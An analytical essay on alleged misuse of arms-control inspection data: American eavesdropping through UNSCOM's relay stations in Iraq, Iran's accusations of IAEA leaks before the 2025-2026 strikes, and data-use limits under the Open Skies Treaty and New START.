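Gellman's report of 2 March 1999 described separate equipment in UNSCOM's video monitoring system. UNSCOM used cameras to watch more than 300 weapons installations and research facilities. Inspectors at first drove out to collect the tapes, but in March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. According to Gellman's sources, the American technicians who installed and maintained the system were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in the structure of the stations and placed some of them near important points in the Iraqi army's communications network.

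The antennas intercepted microwave signals, which travel in a narrow beam from hilltop to hilltop and are hard to catch from an aircraft or satellite. The signals carried everyday messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. American military planners valued these messages, but UNSCOM did not need them. One inspector said the agency had no interest in the "troop rotation policy" of an Iraqi army corps.

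The United States decided not to tell Ekeus or Butler. One official said it had not wanted its access to depend on a multinational body that might stop operating. Officials had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control, but thought discovery unlikely and the stakes in Iraq high enough to justify the risk. According to Gellman's sources, the CIA told Charles Duelfer, the American deputy to both chairmen, to keep UNSCOM's headquarters from interfering. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls.

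This account rests on unnamed officials and on documents that the newspaper did not publish. The State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, would neither confirm nor deny it. Ekeus at first thought it could not be true, because Iraqi technicians were always taking the stations apart and would have noticed anything odd. In April he told FRONTLINE that the operation had been wrong and showed "a fatal lack of judgment". Butler said only that it would have been wrong if it had happened. But the US government asked the *Post* to withhold the names of three of the technicians, and its spokesmen would not repeat officials' flat denials from January. Officials would have had little reason to do either if the story had been invented, so the hidden antennas probably existed, though this is not proven.

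UNSCOM was vulnerable to this espionage because it could not check the staff and equipment it had borrowed. The engineer who designed the relays told UNSCOM very little about his work. UNSCOM's director of operations, an American colonel, clashed with him repeatedly until Washington recalled the colonel. Some of UNSCOM's technical staff noticed unexplained bursts of radio signals when the U-2 flew over, but could not find the source. Having its own staff and equipment might have prevented this, but would not have been enough to protect the scanner recordings, which in practice became American property once they went to Fort Meade for processing. Even a fully independent agency would have had to eavesdrop on Saddam's bodyguards, because they were moving the weapons.

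### Did inspections guide the bombs?

On 15 December 1998 Butler reported to the Security Council that Iraq had not given the full cooperation it had promised. The United States and Britain had expected this and, according to the Arms Control Association, had ordered their forces two days earlier to attack on 16 December. The strikes, called Operation Desert Fox, lasted four days.

Ritter's case that the planners used his teams' findings rests mainly on the bombing of a barracks in Tikrit. American briefers showed a photograph of the site after the raids, and bombs had hit the places where the commander and Saddam's bodyguards slept. Ritter told FRONTLINE that nobody could have known about these places without having been inside, and that only his inspectors had been. Butler strongly doubted this. He thought the Pentagon had too many sources to depend on a single one for targeting, and that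 Ritter could not know which it had used.

The rest of the target list is weak evidence that the eavesdropping guided the bombing. Lynch reported that the bombs also hit the headquarters of the Special Security Organization and the home of the man who ran the concealment effort, but he considered it unclear whether the eavesdropping had guided them. American planners who wanted to punish Iraq for hiding weapons would have chosen these targets anyway. The officials who spoke to TIME conceded that the automatic devices had recorded details about possible bombing targets, and one of them said that the information "helped us only moderately". That official admitted that the information was useful, but not that anyone used it to choose a target.

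The Tikrit claim also concerns derivative use of lawful access rather than eavesdropping. Ritter's inspectors had seen the barracks on an inspection, and if the planners did use what they saw, a routine debriefing could have supplied it without a leaked document. Only the American targeting files could show when the planners first listed those buildings and how they knew about them. Without those files, the claim remains an allegation of misuse by a well-placed witness who had resigned four months before the raids and was in a bitter dispute with his own government.

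### The unfinished accounts

The inspectors left Iraq just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years. In January 1999 the Security Council asked a panel to advise on how to restart inspections. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) reports that UNSCOM had destroyed or accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles, and had supervised or certified the disposal of over 88,000 chemical munitions and over 600 tonnes of chemical agent. The panel concluded that most of the banned programmes were gone. Several questions remained, including what had happened to 550 shells filled with mustard gas and how much work Iraq had done on biological weapons.

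Most of the destruction had taken place before the end of 1994, as the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix pointed out in a June 2003 interview, Arms Control Today's *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*. Both eavesdropping operations started later, so the espionage did not leave Iraq with a large arsenal. It did make the remaining questions harder to settle, because Iraq could now say with some justice that inspectors were spies. A week before Gellman's report, a State Department spokesman had dismissed such charges as useful only to Saddam's "propaganda machine".

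Espionage was only one cause of UNSCOM's end. Iraq had obstructed the inspectors since 1991, when its soldiers fired over their heads. David Kay, who had led some of the early inspections, told FRONTLINE that Iraq had undermined UNSCOM and that Ritter had finished it off by talking. Ritter mostly blamed Washington, which had given Iraq little reason to cooperate by saying in 1997 that sanctions would stay even if Iraq disarmed. The Arms Control Association reported that after the strikes, Iraq refused even to discuss new inspections until the Council lifted the sanctions.

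The disclosures damaged UNSCOM's position at the United Nations. China, France and Russia already wanted to replace it with something less confrontational. According to TIME, American officials were convinced that people close to Secretary-General Kofi Annan had leaked his "concern" about the spying to get rid of Butler. The magazine gave no evidence for this beyond the officials' belief. Butler reportedly told associates in private that if the relay story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers".

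The open questions about Iraq's weapons mattered a great deal by 2003. Blix said in June that year that he had warned explicitly against treating weapons that were "not accounted for" as weapons that existed, but many in the American military expected to find them everywhere after the invasion. At that point they had found none. American forces did recover almost 5,000 chemical munitions between 2004 and 2011, but these were remnants from the 1980s. If Iraq was no longer hiding an arsenal, it must have had another reason to obstruct inspectors for years. Blix suggested pride, or a wish to keep enemies guessing. A simpler possibility for the late 1990s is that Saddam was protecting the bodyguards and offices that kept him alive. If so, the intrusive searches caused some of the behaviour that outsiders took as proof of hidden weapons.

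### Letting intelligence in but not out

Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the panel's report never mentions the spying scandal and that 14 of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA. Duelfer was one of them. Many of the panel's proposals still match the weaknesses that the scandal exposed. The panel proposed that the United Nations employ more of the staff directly and limit the number whom governments supplied free of charge. All staff would count as international civil servants, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Under the proposals, the agency would buy monitoring technology independently, set specifications for every installed device down to its power unit, and have qualified people maintain it. It would also do more scientific analysis in-house and be able to draw its own conclusions from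 aerial photographs.

Amorim's panel recommended that the relationship with agencies supplying intelligence "should be one-way only". Inspectors could ask a supplier to clarify a tip, but would give nothing in return. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, read this as a response to the reports of American spying. The panel also said that nobody should use the monitoring system for any purpose outside the Council's resolutions. It wanted an enforceable agreement with each employee, which would help against an inspector who disclosed information but would not bind a government that hid an antenna in a relay station.

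The Council adopted Resolution 1284 in December 1999, after what the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, calls a prolonged debate. The resolution replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which was to work along the lines the panel had proposed. Blix, who had earlier run the IAEA, became its chairman. Iraq did not let the inspectors in until November 2002, and they left in March 2003, shortly before the invasion.

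Blix thought the new arrangement had worked. He told Arms Control Today that UNMOVIC had been independent of intelligence agencies while getting help from them, and that Iraq had never denied it access, whereas UNSCOM had met many refusals. The reforms probably deserve only part of the credit. Blix had also told his inspectors not to humiliate or provoke the Iraqis, and an American invasion force was gathering nearby. Richard Haass, a former White House adviser, had said that Saddam complied with the 1991 inspections only because he feared American force. Saddam had more reason to fear it in 2003.

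The one-way rule did not stop governments from sharing what they knew. They provided little intelligence at first, but more after the Council passed a tougher resolution in November 2002 and Blix met President Bush. By January he had no complaint about the number of sites suggested, but their quality was poor. UNMOVIC visited many of the sites and found something at only three, none of it connected with weapons of mass destruction. American teams searched the remaining sites after the invasion and did no better, so the problem was the quality of the tips, many of which came from defectors, rather than the rule.

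It is harder to say whether intelligence also leaked out of UNMOVIC. Blix was judging his own organisation and could vouch only for what he knew. Ekeus had also thought he controlled what went on under UNSCOM's name, and he found the story of the relay stations hard to believe when he first heard it.

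## Did nuclear inspection data help anyone strike Iran?

Iran accuses the IAEA of much the same thing that Ritter alleged about UNSCOM. It says the agency exposed Iranian scientists to assassins, gave saboteurs useful information and helped Israel and the United States with their attacks. The two countries bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day war in June 2025 and launched a second offensive on 28 February 2026.

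No independently confirmed evidence shows that a secret leak from the agency helped with any of this. Confidential reports about Iran have often reached the press, though, and the agency's governing Board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, a day before Israel attacked. An inspector who passes a file to a spy breaks the agency's rules, and so does an official who gives a confidential report to a journalist, even if no attacker learns anything from it. Voting on inspection reports is part of the Board's job, even if a government then treats the vote as a reason for war. Iranian officials tend to treat all three as one offence.

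### Rules about telling

The IAEA's Statute forbids the agency's staff to disclose industrial secrets or "other confidential information." Staff also may not take instructions from anyone outside the agency, and member states promise not to try to influence them. The Statute does not specify what anyone may use the information for.

The safeguards documents are more detailed. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the oldest version still in use, which dates from the 1960s. That version bars the agency from publishing or passing on what it learns through safeguards, with three exceptions. The agency may give specific information to the Board and to staff who need it, but only as far as its safeguards work requires. The Board may publish summarised lists of the items under safeguards. It may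 publish anything further only if all the states directly concerned agree.

INFCIRC/153 is the model for the agreements that states without nuclear weapons, including Iran, sign under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its fifth paragraph repeats the ban almost word for word, again with an exception for specific information. The Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement, gives inspectors wider access. The preamble to the version published by the UK government (2018) adds "technological" secrets to the commercial and industrial ones that the IAEA must protect. Article 15 of the protocol requires a strict regime against disclosure, which the Board must approve and review.

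The Board approved such a regime in 1997. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes how it works. Staff see only what their safeguards duties require. They sign a confidentiality undertaking before they get access and again when they leave, and they remain bound by it afterwards. The safeguards department keeps its files on a separate network, encrypts portable devices, logs all activity and locks classified papers in safes. Internal and external auditors check these measures. The document lists three principles of information security, none of which covers how authorised readers use the information: confidentiality, availability to those who need the information, and integrity, meaning that nobody has tampered with it.

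A few clauses come close to limiting how information is used. The 1960s document lets the agency review a plant's design for the "sole purpose" of making sure safeguards will work there, and the need-to-know rule ties each employee's access to safeguards work. But these clauses bind only the agency, so a government that lawfully receives a report on an enrichment plant could pass it to its air force without breaking them.

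Under the Statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board tells the state to correct the breach and informs all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not comply in a reasonable time, the Board may cut off assistance and ask for the return of nuclear materials and equipment, and the agency may suspend the state's membership rights. Military action is not on this list, but the list covers only what the agency may do and does not limit a member state that decides to act alone.

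### Confidential reports in the press

Greco found in 1991 that the IAEA had kept its secrets well, but its record on reports about Iran has been much worse. In August 2015, Iran's ambassador to the agency protested after the Associated Press obtained a confidential document about the Parchin military site, according to Worthy News' *Iran angered by IAEA leak on secret side deals after Parchin report*. The document described how Iranian experts would collect soil samples and photographs there for the agency.

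In late 2020, Reuters reported from another confidential document that Iran planned to install three more groups of advanced centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in its underground plant at Natanz. Kazem Gharibabadi, then Iran's ambassador, threatened legal action. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*, he said Iran had been objecting to the agency's handling of confidential information for more than two decades. He blamed how detailed the reports were and how the agency distributed them to its members.

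The complaint about detail is weaker than it looks. An air force would be interested in which machines stand in a plant built to survive bombing. But the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers allowed Iran to use only its oldest type of centrifuge in that plant. The Board needed to know both the type of machine and the building to judge whether Iran was keeping the deal, so neither was collateral information. The complaint about distribution is stronger, because confidential reports have kept reaching the press. The Associated Press saw another one after the 2025 war, according to its story carried by Newsday, and a further one was the basis for ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026).

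In November 2026 Esmaeil Baghaei, the spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry, blamed the repeated leaks on American and European pressure and called them a structural and intentional flaw in the agency's management. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported his remarks in *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), but gave no evidence that the agency's managers intended the leaks. The news stories show that leaks happen, but not who is responsible. The Associated Press described the report it saw after the 2025 war as circulated to member states, so a diplomat could have leaked it as easily as an agency official.

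The leaks probably added little to what an attacker knew. Israel and the United States are both members of the agency, and the United States sits on the Board, so it can read the reports on Iran directly. Press leaks matter more for coercion, because a government that wants sanctions can point to an alarming headline before Iran can answer the report. They also give Iran a documented grievance, while some of its other grievances are undocumented.

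### The scientists

Attackers have killed several Iranian nuclear scientists since 2010. In January 2012 a bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at Natanz. Iran's deputy ambassador told the Security Council that the killers might have used information from UN bodies, including from the agency's interviews with scientists. He pointed out that Ahmadi Roshan had recently met inspectors. The meeting would explain how the agency could have known who he was, but it is not evidence that anyone there passed on his name.

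The ambassador also mentioned the Security Council's sanctions lists, which are a more obvious source for some of the victims. In 2007 the Council published the names of Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in Resolution 1747, with short descriptions of their work. A bomb wounded Abbasi-Davani in 2010, and an attack near Tehran killed Fakhrizadeh in 2020. An assassin would also need to know a scientist's home address and driving route to work, which agents in Tehran could find out but an inspector at a plant would have little reason to know.

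In June 2025, Iranian news agencies made the more specific claim that documents Iran had taken from Israel showed the IAEA giving Israel the names of scientists who were later killed. Such documents would be serious evidence if authentic, but no independent body is known to have confirmed them, and Iran published its account of them just as the IAEA Board was preparing to vote against Iran.

### Sabotage

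On 8 September 2026 Iran's official news agency, IRNA, reported the government's claim that confidentiality breaches at the IAEA had exposed information that saboteurs later used against plants under safeguards. The two-sentence report, *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026), does not name any plant, document or official responsible for a leak.

Saboteurs struck a centrifuge workshop at Karaj in June 2021 and damaged the agency's cameras. According to the International Crisis Group, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation criticised the agency for failing to condemn the attack and said that its silence had "effectively encouraged" such acts. He also said that the damaged cameras did not need replacing. He was accusing the agency of cowardice or bias, not of leaking information. Iranian officials later said they were investigating whether the saboteurs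 had used the cameras. The agency called the idea absurd.

The best-documented theft of IAEA secrets benefited Iran. In 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Iranian officials had obtained confidential agency records in the 2000s and used them to prepare for inspectors' questions. The evidence came from an archive that agents of Israel, Iran's main enemy, had stolen from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. But Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, also said in June 2025 that the Iranian authorities had possessed agency documents.

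This makes Iran's protests about confidentiality look selective, but it also lends them some support, because if Iran could obtain the agency's files, a larger intelligence service probably could too. The stolen archive also gave Israel information on Iran's sites and scientists that did not come from inspectors.

### The vote and the attack of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had proposed the resolution, and the vote was not unanimous. Before the vote, the agency's staff had written a report at the Board's request. It reviewed old questions about undeclared nuclear work, discrepancies in Iran's accounts of its material and Iran's failure to give credible explanations.

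Iran said that the report was politically motivated and had given its enemies an impetus to attack. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, held Grossi and the agency "fully responsible". In *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, nuclear policy researcher Darya Dolzikova accepts that the Board is political. But she finds it unconvincing that politics drove the report, because agency staff had documented the same concerns under several Directors General. The report also said that the agency had no credible indication of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme still under way in Iran, which did not support the case for an attack.

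The Board's finding of non-compliance also did not confirm a secret weapons programme. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, points out that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the safeguards agreements define non-compliance. The agency has to detect when nuclear material may have gone missing "for purposes unknown", but it doesn't have to prove that anyone is building a bomb. Alvira thinks this distinction needs stressing because of reports that Israel timed its strikes to follow the resolution and used it as grounds for war.

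The resolution probably did not make Israel decide to attack. According to RUSI, Israel cited its own intelligence, and an air campaign against a country's nuclear industry takes more than a day to plan. The vote may still have affected the date, and it made the attack easier to defend in public. Inspection information did help Israel in this way, but through a procedure that Iran had accepted when it signed its safeguards agreement. The agency's confidentiality rules could not have prevented this, because the Board is entitled to read the reports and the Statute requires the Board to announce a breach.

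Iran also suspects that inspection data helped with the targeting itself. The locations of its main plants were publicly known, and satellites had photographed them for years. The IAEA says it had contracts with about 20 commercial suppliers of satellite images by 2014, and governments have better cameras of their own. Inspectors could have added details that satellites can't see, such as the layout of an underground hall or the room where Iran kept its most highly enriched uranium. Reuters reported that much of the enriched uranium had probably survived the strikes. This may mean that the attackers did not know exactly where it was, but it may equally mean that Iran had moved it or that it lay too deep for their bombs.

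As with the barracks in Tikrit, only the American and Israeli targeting files could show whether inspection data helped anyone strike Iran. Iran has less evidence than Ritter, who could at least identify particular buildings.

Governments also give the agency information, and Iran objects to that too. It dismissed one classified report as resting on "fabricated Israeli intelligence", according to Ynet's *Iran denies IAEA claims of undeclared nuclear activity, blames Israel for 'sabotage'*. The IAEA said in 2014 that tips from states and other outsiders made up a very small part of its information, and that some had proved accurate and others not credible. Taking tips does not breach confidentiality, but a state that supplies one can learn something from where inspectors go next. For that reason, Amorim's panel wanted UNSCOM's successor to give no information back to the states that supplied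 it.

RUSI's commentary considers giving nuclear plants under safeguards special protection from attack in international law. This would avoid the problem of proof, because the victim of an attack would not need to show where the attacker got its information about the plant. The commentary also notes a drawback, which is that such a ban would rule out force against a state about to build a bomb. Safeguards have not protected plants so far. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 while it was under IAEA inspection.

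### Grossi's remarks in 2026

After the second offensive began, Iran also objected to Grossi's own public remarks. On 18 March 2026, during a visit to Washington, he said that the agency did not know the status of a new Iranian enrichment plant in an underground complex at Isfahan. Iran International's *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks* quotes him as saying, "It is underground, but we haven't visited it yet." Iran's mission in Vienna protested the next day that disclosing sensitive safeguards information without authorisation breached Iran's safeguards agreement and the Statute. Mehr News Agency's *Iran slams Grossi's remarks as violation of safeguards deal* claimed that he had also referred to the "coordinates" of stockpiles and sites.

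This complaint has a better basis in the rules than most of the others. Paragraph 5 bars the agency from publishing *any* information it obtains through safeguards, not just secrets. If the agency knew of the Isfahan plant only because Iran had declared it, Grossi needed an exception to name it in public. If the location was already public, he revealed little. The bombing had started more than two weeks before his remarks, so they cannot have guided the opening strikes. They could in principle have drawn attention to Isfahan afterwards, but the words that Iran International quoted contain no coordinates, and inspectors had never visited the plant, so they could not describe what was inside.

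Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, went further in November. He told the Russian broadcaster RT that Grossi had in effect become one of Iran's enemies and was "relaying information" to the others. *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026), a report by Cuba's state news agency, Prensa Latina, gives no example of what Grossi allegedly passed on, when or to whom. The IAEA did not immediately respond. In the same interview, which Anadolu Agency's *İran* covers in Turkish, Eslami was answering questions about President Trump's threat to bomb another site, Pickaxe Mountain. He had a strong political reason to discredit the IAEA, but Iran also had grounds to fear another attack.

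### What inspectors can no longer check

In early July 2025, in response to the first war, President Pezeshkian signed a law that suspended cooperation with the agency until Iran had assurances about the safety of its sites and scientists. Inspectors left on 4 July and Iran removed the agency's cameras, according to an anonymous analyst in Tehran writing for the Stimson Center. Under the law, the Supreme National Security Council, the country's highest security body, decides whether inspectors can return.

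On 9 September 2025 Araghchi and the agency reached a partial agreement on steps to restart inspections. Within days, Iran's security council warned that it would suspend the agreement after "any hostile action", and it counted the return of UN sanctions as hostile, according to *Iran warns sanctions would derail ties with UN atomic watchdog* (2025). Britain, France and Germany had already asked for the sanctions to return because of Iran's breaches of the 2015 deal. The sanctions took effect on 28 September, and Iran said it would suspend the agreement, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reported.

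Iran had other reasons besides fear of leaks. It had been restricting inspectors for years before the war, partly in response to the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal. It was also angry that the agency had not condemned the strikes as strongly as it wanted, and it was using access to bargain. Even so, its conditions show how much the attacks had changed the terms of inspection. Pezeshkian asked the French president what guarantee Iran had that its plants would not be bombed again even if it cooperated. The agency could not give one, because it has no power to stop an attack. RUSI's commentary warns that other states may now conclude that openness helps an enemy find targets or justify hitting them. This fear reflects the transparency–security trade-off, and it can make states less open to inspectors whether or not any inspector leaked information.

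The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60% when Israel first attacked. By the agency's measure, that would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, to the roughly 90% considered weapons-grade. Inspectors have not been able to verify the stockpile at the bombed sites since. A Board resolution in November 2025 demanded that Iran account for it "without delay", but by June 2026 Iran had not done so, and the United States was circulating a draft with much the same demand. That month Trump told NBC that he knew exactly where the uranium was. Inspectors could not check his claim because they still had no access to the bombed plants.

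## What happens when rival states inspect each other?

Iran complained about an international agency that, at least in principle, stands between it and its enemies. The Open Skies Treaty and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had no such intermediary. Russian and American officers inspected each other's territory, and their findings went directly to two governments that were aiming nuclear missiles at each other. Open Skies explicitly limited how the information could be used, while New START's main text had only secrecy rules. Both treaties led to accusations about targeting, but nobody has publicly proved that data from either guided an attack.

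### A copy for each side

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in effect from 2002, revived Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual aerial photography, which Khrushchev had dismissed as spying. It let members fly unarmed aircraft over any part of one another's territory at short notice. By 2019 they had made more than 1,500 flights, including nearly 200 by the United States over Russia and about 70 by Russia over the United States, according to *U.S. to Withdraw From Open Skies Treaty* (Reif and Bugos, 2020).

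The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992), as reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, limited what a flight could collect, which was a form of minimisation. Camera resolution could be no finer than 30 centimetres, and radar resolution no finer than three metres. Every sensor had to be of a type that all members could buy. The sensors stayed covered on the way to and from the host's territory, and the covers could be removed only from outside the aircraft. The treaty also banned equipment for intercepting radio signals, the kind the Americans had reportedly hidden in UNSCOM's relay stations. Officials from the host state flew on the aircraft.

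Both sides received the pictures after the flight. The Government of Canada, one of the treaty's two depositaries, publishes the rules. The crew could not transmit anything during the flight, and they sealed the film with both sides watching. The side that developed it had to let two officials from the other side observe. If there were two original negatives, each side kept one, and the side that had not supplied the aircraft chose first. If there was only one, the visiting state kept it and the host could have a complete copy. Any other member could request copies from the state that had made the flight, but had to notify the state that was flown over.

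The host therefore knew exactly what the visitor had photographed, which Iraq never did with UNSCOM's U-2 film. It could also work out what interested the visitor, as Alexandra Bell, a former State Department adviser, said of Russian flights over the United States in an interview republished by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2020). But the two sides did not benefit equally from sharing the pictures, because a photograph of an American power station is much more useful to a Russian missile planner than to an American one.

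The treaty addresses this problem in Article IX, which requires that data from the flights "shall be used exclusively for the attainment of the purposes of this Treaty". This use limit binds governments as well as their inspectors and covers derivative use, so it is stronger than the clause in the 1990 treaty on conventional forces.

The clause was weak because the treaty states its purposes only in the preamble, and broadly: openness about military activities, help with checking arms control agreements, and preventing and managing crises. It was also hard to enforce. Members could take a complaint to the Open Skies Consultative Commission, but the commission decided by consensus, so the accused state could block any finding. Another article made members pay for damage they caused "in the course of the implementation of this Treaty", wording that fits damage from an aircraft crash better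 than damage from a missile strike.

### The charge of May 2020

On 21 May 2020 the US Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, announced that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty. Most of his complaints were about access. Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, its enclave on the Baltic, to 500 kilometres. It had barred flights over a strip along its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia, and in September 2019 it had refused an American and Canadian flight over a military exercise.

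Pompeo also accused Russia of misusing the pictures, saying that Moscow "appears to use Open Skies imagery" to support a doctrine of targeting critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe with precision-guided conventional weapons. He called the treaty in Russian hands "a tool to facilitate military coercion" (Defense One, 2020).

American officials differed in how certain they were that Russia was using the Open Skies Treaty for military targeting. The Pentagon said only that Russia "may use it for military targeting", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's decision to withdraw from Open Skies Treaty*. Marshall Billingslea, the president's envoy for arms control, said in an interview for PBS's *U.S. points to Russian treaty violations as cause for American withdrawal* that Russia was "actually abusing the treaty to target our critical infrastructure". When reporters asked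 for details, Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, said he was not at liberty to give them. He added that the Russian conduct was "not a violation per se" but was deeply corrosive to trust.

The allies did not join the United States in withdrawing from the Treaty on Open Skies. Twelve European governments regretted the American decision and called the treaty "functioning and useful", although they shared American concerns about how Russia was carrying it out. Germany's foreign minister said that he and his French, Polish and British colleagues had repeatedly told Pompeo that those concerns did not justify leaving. *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, reports these statements.

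Critics also doubted that the flights could have helped Russia much. *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) quotes Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who had run the US Navy's submarine missile programme and told Congress in 2016 that the flights were "of only incremental value" beyond Russia's other sources. Billingslea himself argued that the treaty was out of date because anyone could download commercial satellite pictures in seconds. The critics asked how pictures from the flights could be both outdated and a serious threat.

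The two American claims are less contradictory than they look, because Russia's satellites were worse than America's and Russia could therefore gain more from aircraft. A former senior US official told Reif and Bugos that treaty flights could follow infrastructure that is hard to photograph in a single satellite pass. Russia may therefore have obtained something useful, but this shows only that misuse was possible. The US government never published evidence that it had happened.

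### "Not a violation per se"

The use Ford described is hard to reconcile with Article IX. If Russia used pictures from the flights to choose missile targets, it used them for something other than openness, arms control or crisis prevention, and the word "exclusively" rules out any other purpose. A Russian lawyer might answer that the preamble also mentions peace and stability, and that the ability to hit an enemy's power stations deters war. But that reading would permit almost any military use.

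Perhaps Ford meant that Russia had broken no rule by taking the pictures. Canfil (2020), in *The U.S. Will Exit the Open Skies Treaty and It's Unclear Why*, argues that nothing in the treaty forbids a flight to observe infrastructure or the president's summer retreat in New Jersey. A former White House official had complained that a Russian flight photographed the retreat. Canfil is right about observation, but the American charge was about how Russia used the information. The *American Journal of International Law* note blurs observation and use when it cites him for the view that the treaty does not prohibit "such use of observational information". Neither piece discusses the purpose clause.

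Another possible explanation is that officials lacked evidence they could publish. The United States could get copies of every Russian photograph, so it knew what Russia was looking at. But it would have needed spies or intercepted messages to learn how Russian planners used the pictures, and a formal accusation might have exposed those sources. Carnegie and Carson describe this dilemma.

The United States also had reason not to read the clause too strictly. The former official said that the United States and its allies had used treaty flights to photograph Russian railways, which helped them understand how Russia could transport military equipment, including nuclear warheads. They had also used the flights to preview sites that American inspectors would visit under other nuclear treaties. Previewing those sites fits the purpose of checking arms control agreements, but studying the railways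 is closer to what Pompeo accused Russia of doing, although the official did not say that anyone had used the pictures to pick targets. In response to the American charge, Russia said that the Americans, too, filmed "not only parks and beaches".

According to Canfil, the United States appears never to have raised its concern about infrastructure in the Consultative Commission. Russia could have vetoed any decision there, but a complaint would still have forced both governments to explain what they thought Article IX allowed. The United States instead left the treaty over an alleged misuse that its own official did not call a breach.

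### Pictures for a former member

When the American withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020, Russia became the side worried about misuse. It could no longer fly over the United States, but America's allies could still fly over Russia and pass the pictures to Washington. In October, the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, had warned that these allies would face "a conflict of obligations" (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *Russia Highlights Unresolved Open Skies Issues*). He cited Article IX and proposed that the allies confirm their duties by exchanging diplomatic notes with Russia.

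The text supports Ryabkov fairly well. Article IX makes the data available "to States Parties", and only they have a right to request copies. But the text does not expressly forbid a member from giving a copy to an outsider. A member that did so would break the treaty by implication, either because the data were meant for members or because the outsider used them for its own intelligence work.

On 12 November the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, set out two conditions. Graef reports in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* that Lavrov wanted the other members to confirm in writing that they would not send data on flights over Russia to the United States, and to promise not to close any of their territory to Russian flights because it contained American bases. Russia then submitted a draft decision to the Commission, which could change some data-sharing arrangements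 without formally amending the treaty. The members agreed to discuss the draft on 25 January 2021.

On 22 December, before the meeting, Russia threatened to start withdrawing unless the members accepted its draft in a legally binding form before 1 January. Sixteen European governments refused on 30 December but offered to keep talking in the Commission. Russia announced on 15 January that it was beginning the domestic procedures for withdrawal. The Biden administration told Moscow in May that it would not rejoin, and Putin signed the withdrawal law in June (Rammer, 2021, *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty*). Russia's membership ended on 18 December 2021.

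The Russian delegate in Vienna, Konstantin Gavrilov, claimed to have "clear evidence" that Washington had demanded signed promises from its allies to keep supplying it with Open Skies data. *Russia May Leave Open Skies Treaty* (Reif and Bugos, 2021) reports the claim but no supporting document. The other members rejected the allegation. Russia's fear was reasonable, because NATO governments routinely share intelligence, but it concerned what the allies might do with the data in the future.

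Data security was probably not Russia's main motive. The Carnegie Endowment's *Is There a Future for Open Skies Without Russia?* (2021) argues that the pictures would have added little to what American satellites already supplied, and that Moscow mostly wanted equal political status with Washington. It also criticizes the Europeans for waiting to see whether Biden would bring the United States back and for not taking the Russian concern seriously. It argues that the written promises would have added nothing to what the treaty already required. If so, the allies could have given them with little added legal burden, though by December they would have been giving in to an ultimatum.

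Article XV, which covers withdrawal, requires six months' notice and a conference of the members but contains nothing about data. It leaves open whether a state that withdraws must still respect the use limit for pictures it already holds, which in the American case came from nearly 200 flights, and whether the remaining members may send it new ones. A use limit that continues after withdrawal and a ban on onward transfer to non-members would have answered both questions. Governments could have agreed to these rules easily in 1992, when nobody knew who might leave, but by late 2020 agreeing to them meant siding publicly with Moscow against Washington.

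Even a clear ban would have been hard to check. Russia knew which states had requested copies of pictures taken over its territory, because those states had to notify Russia, but it had no way to see where a copy went next.

### New START's rules on secrecy

New START gave the United States and Russia more detailed information about each other's nuclear forces. They signed it in April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Treaty text* (2010). It limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers and 1,550 warheads. They kept a shared database, notified each other of changes and exchanged diagrams of their sites. Inspectors could visit missile, submarine and air bases to check the declared numbers.

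Article VII of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, as reproduced by NTI, sets the rules for releasing these data. Either government could publish figures on its own forces, and both could release the main totals. They had to agree in a joint commission before publishing anything else they had learned from carrying out the treaty. The article specifically barred them from publishing geographic coordinates, the identifying marks of individual weapons, and site diagrams unless both consented.

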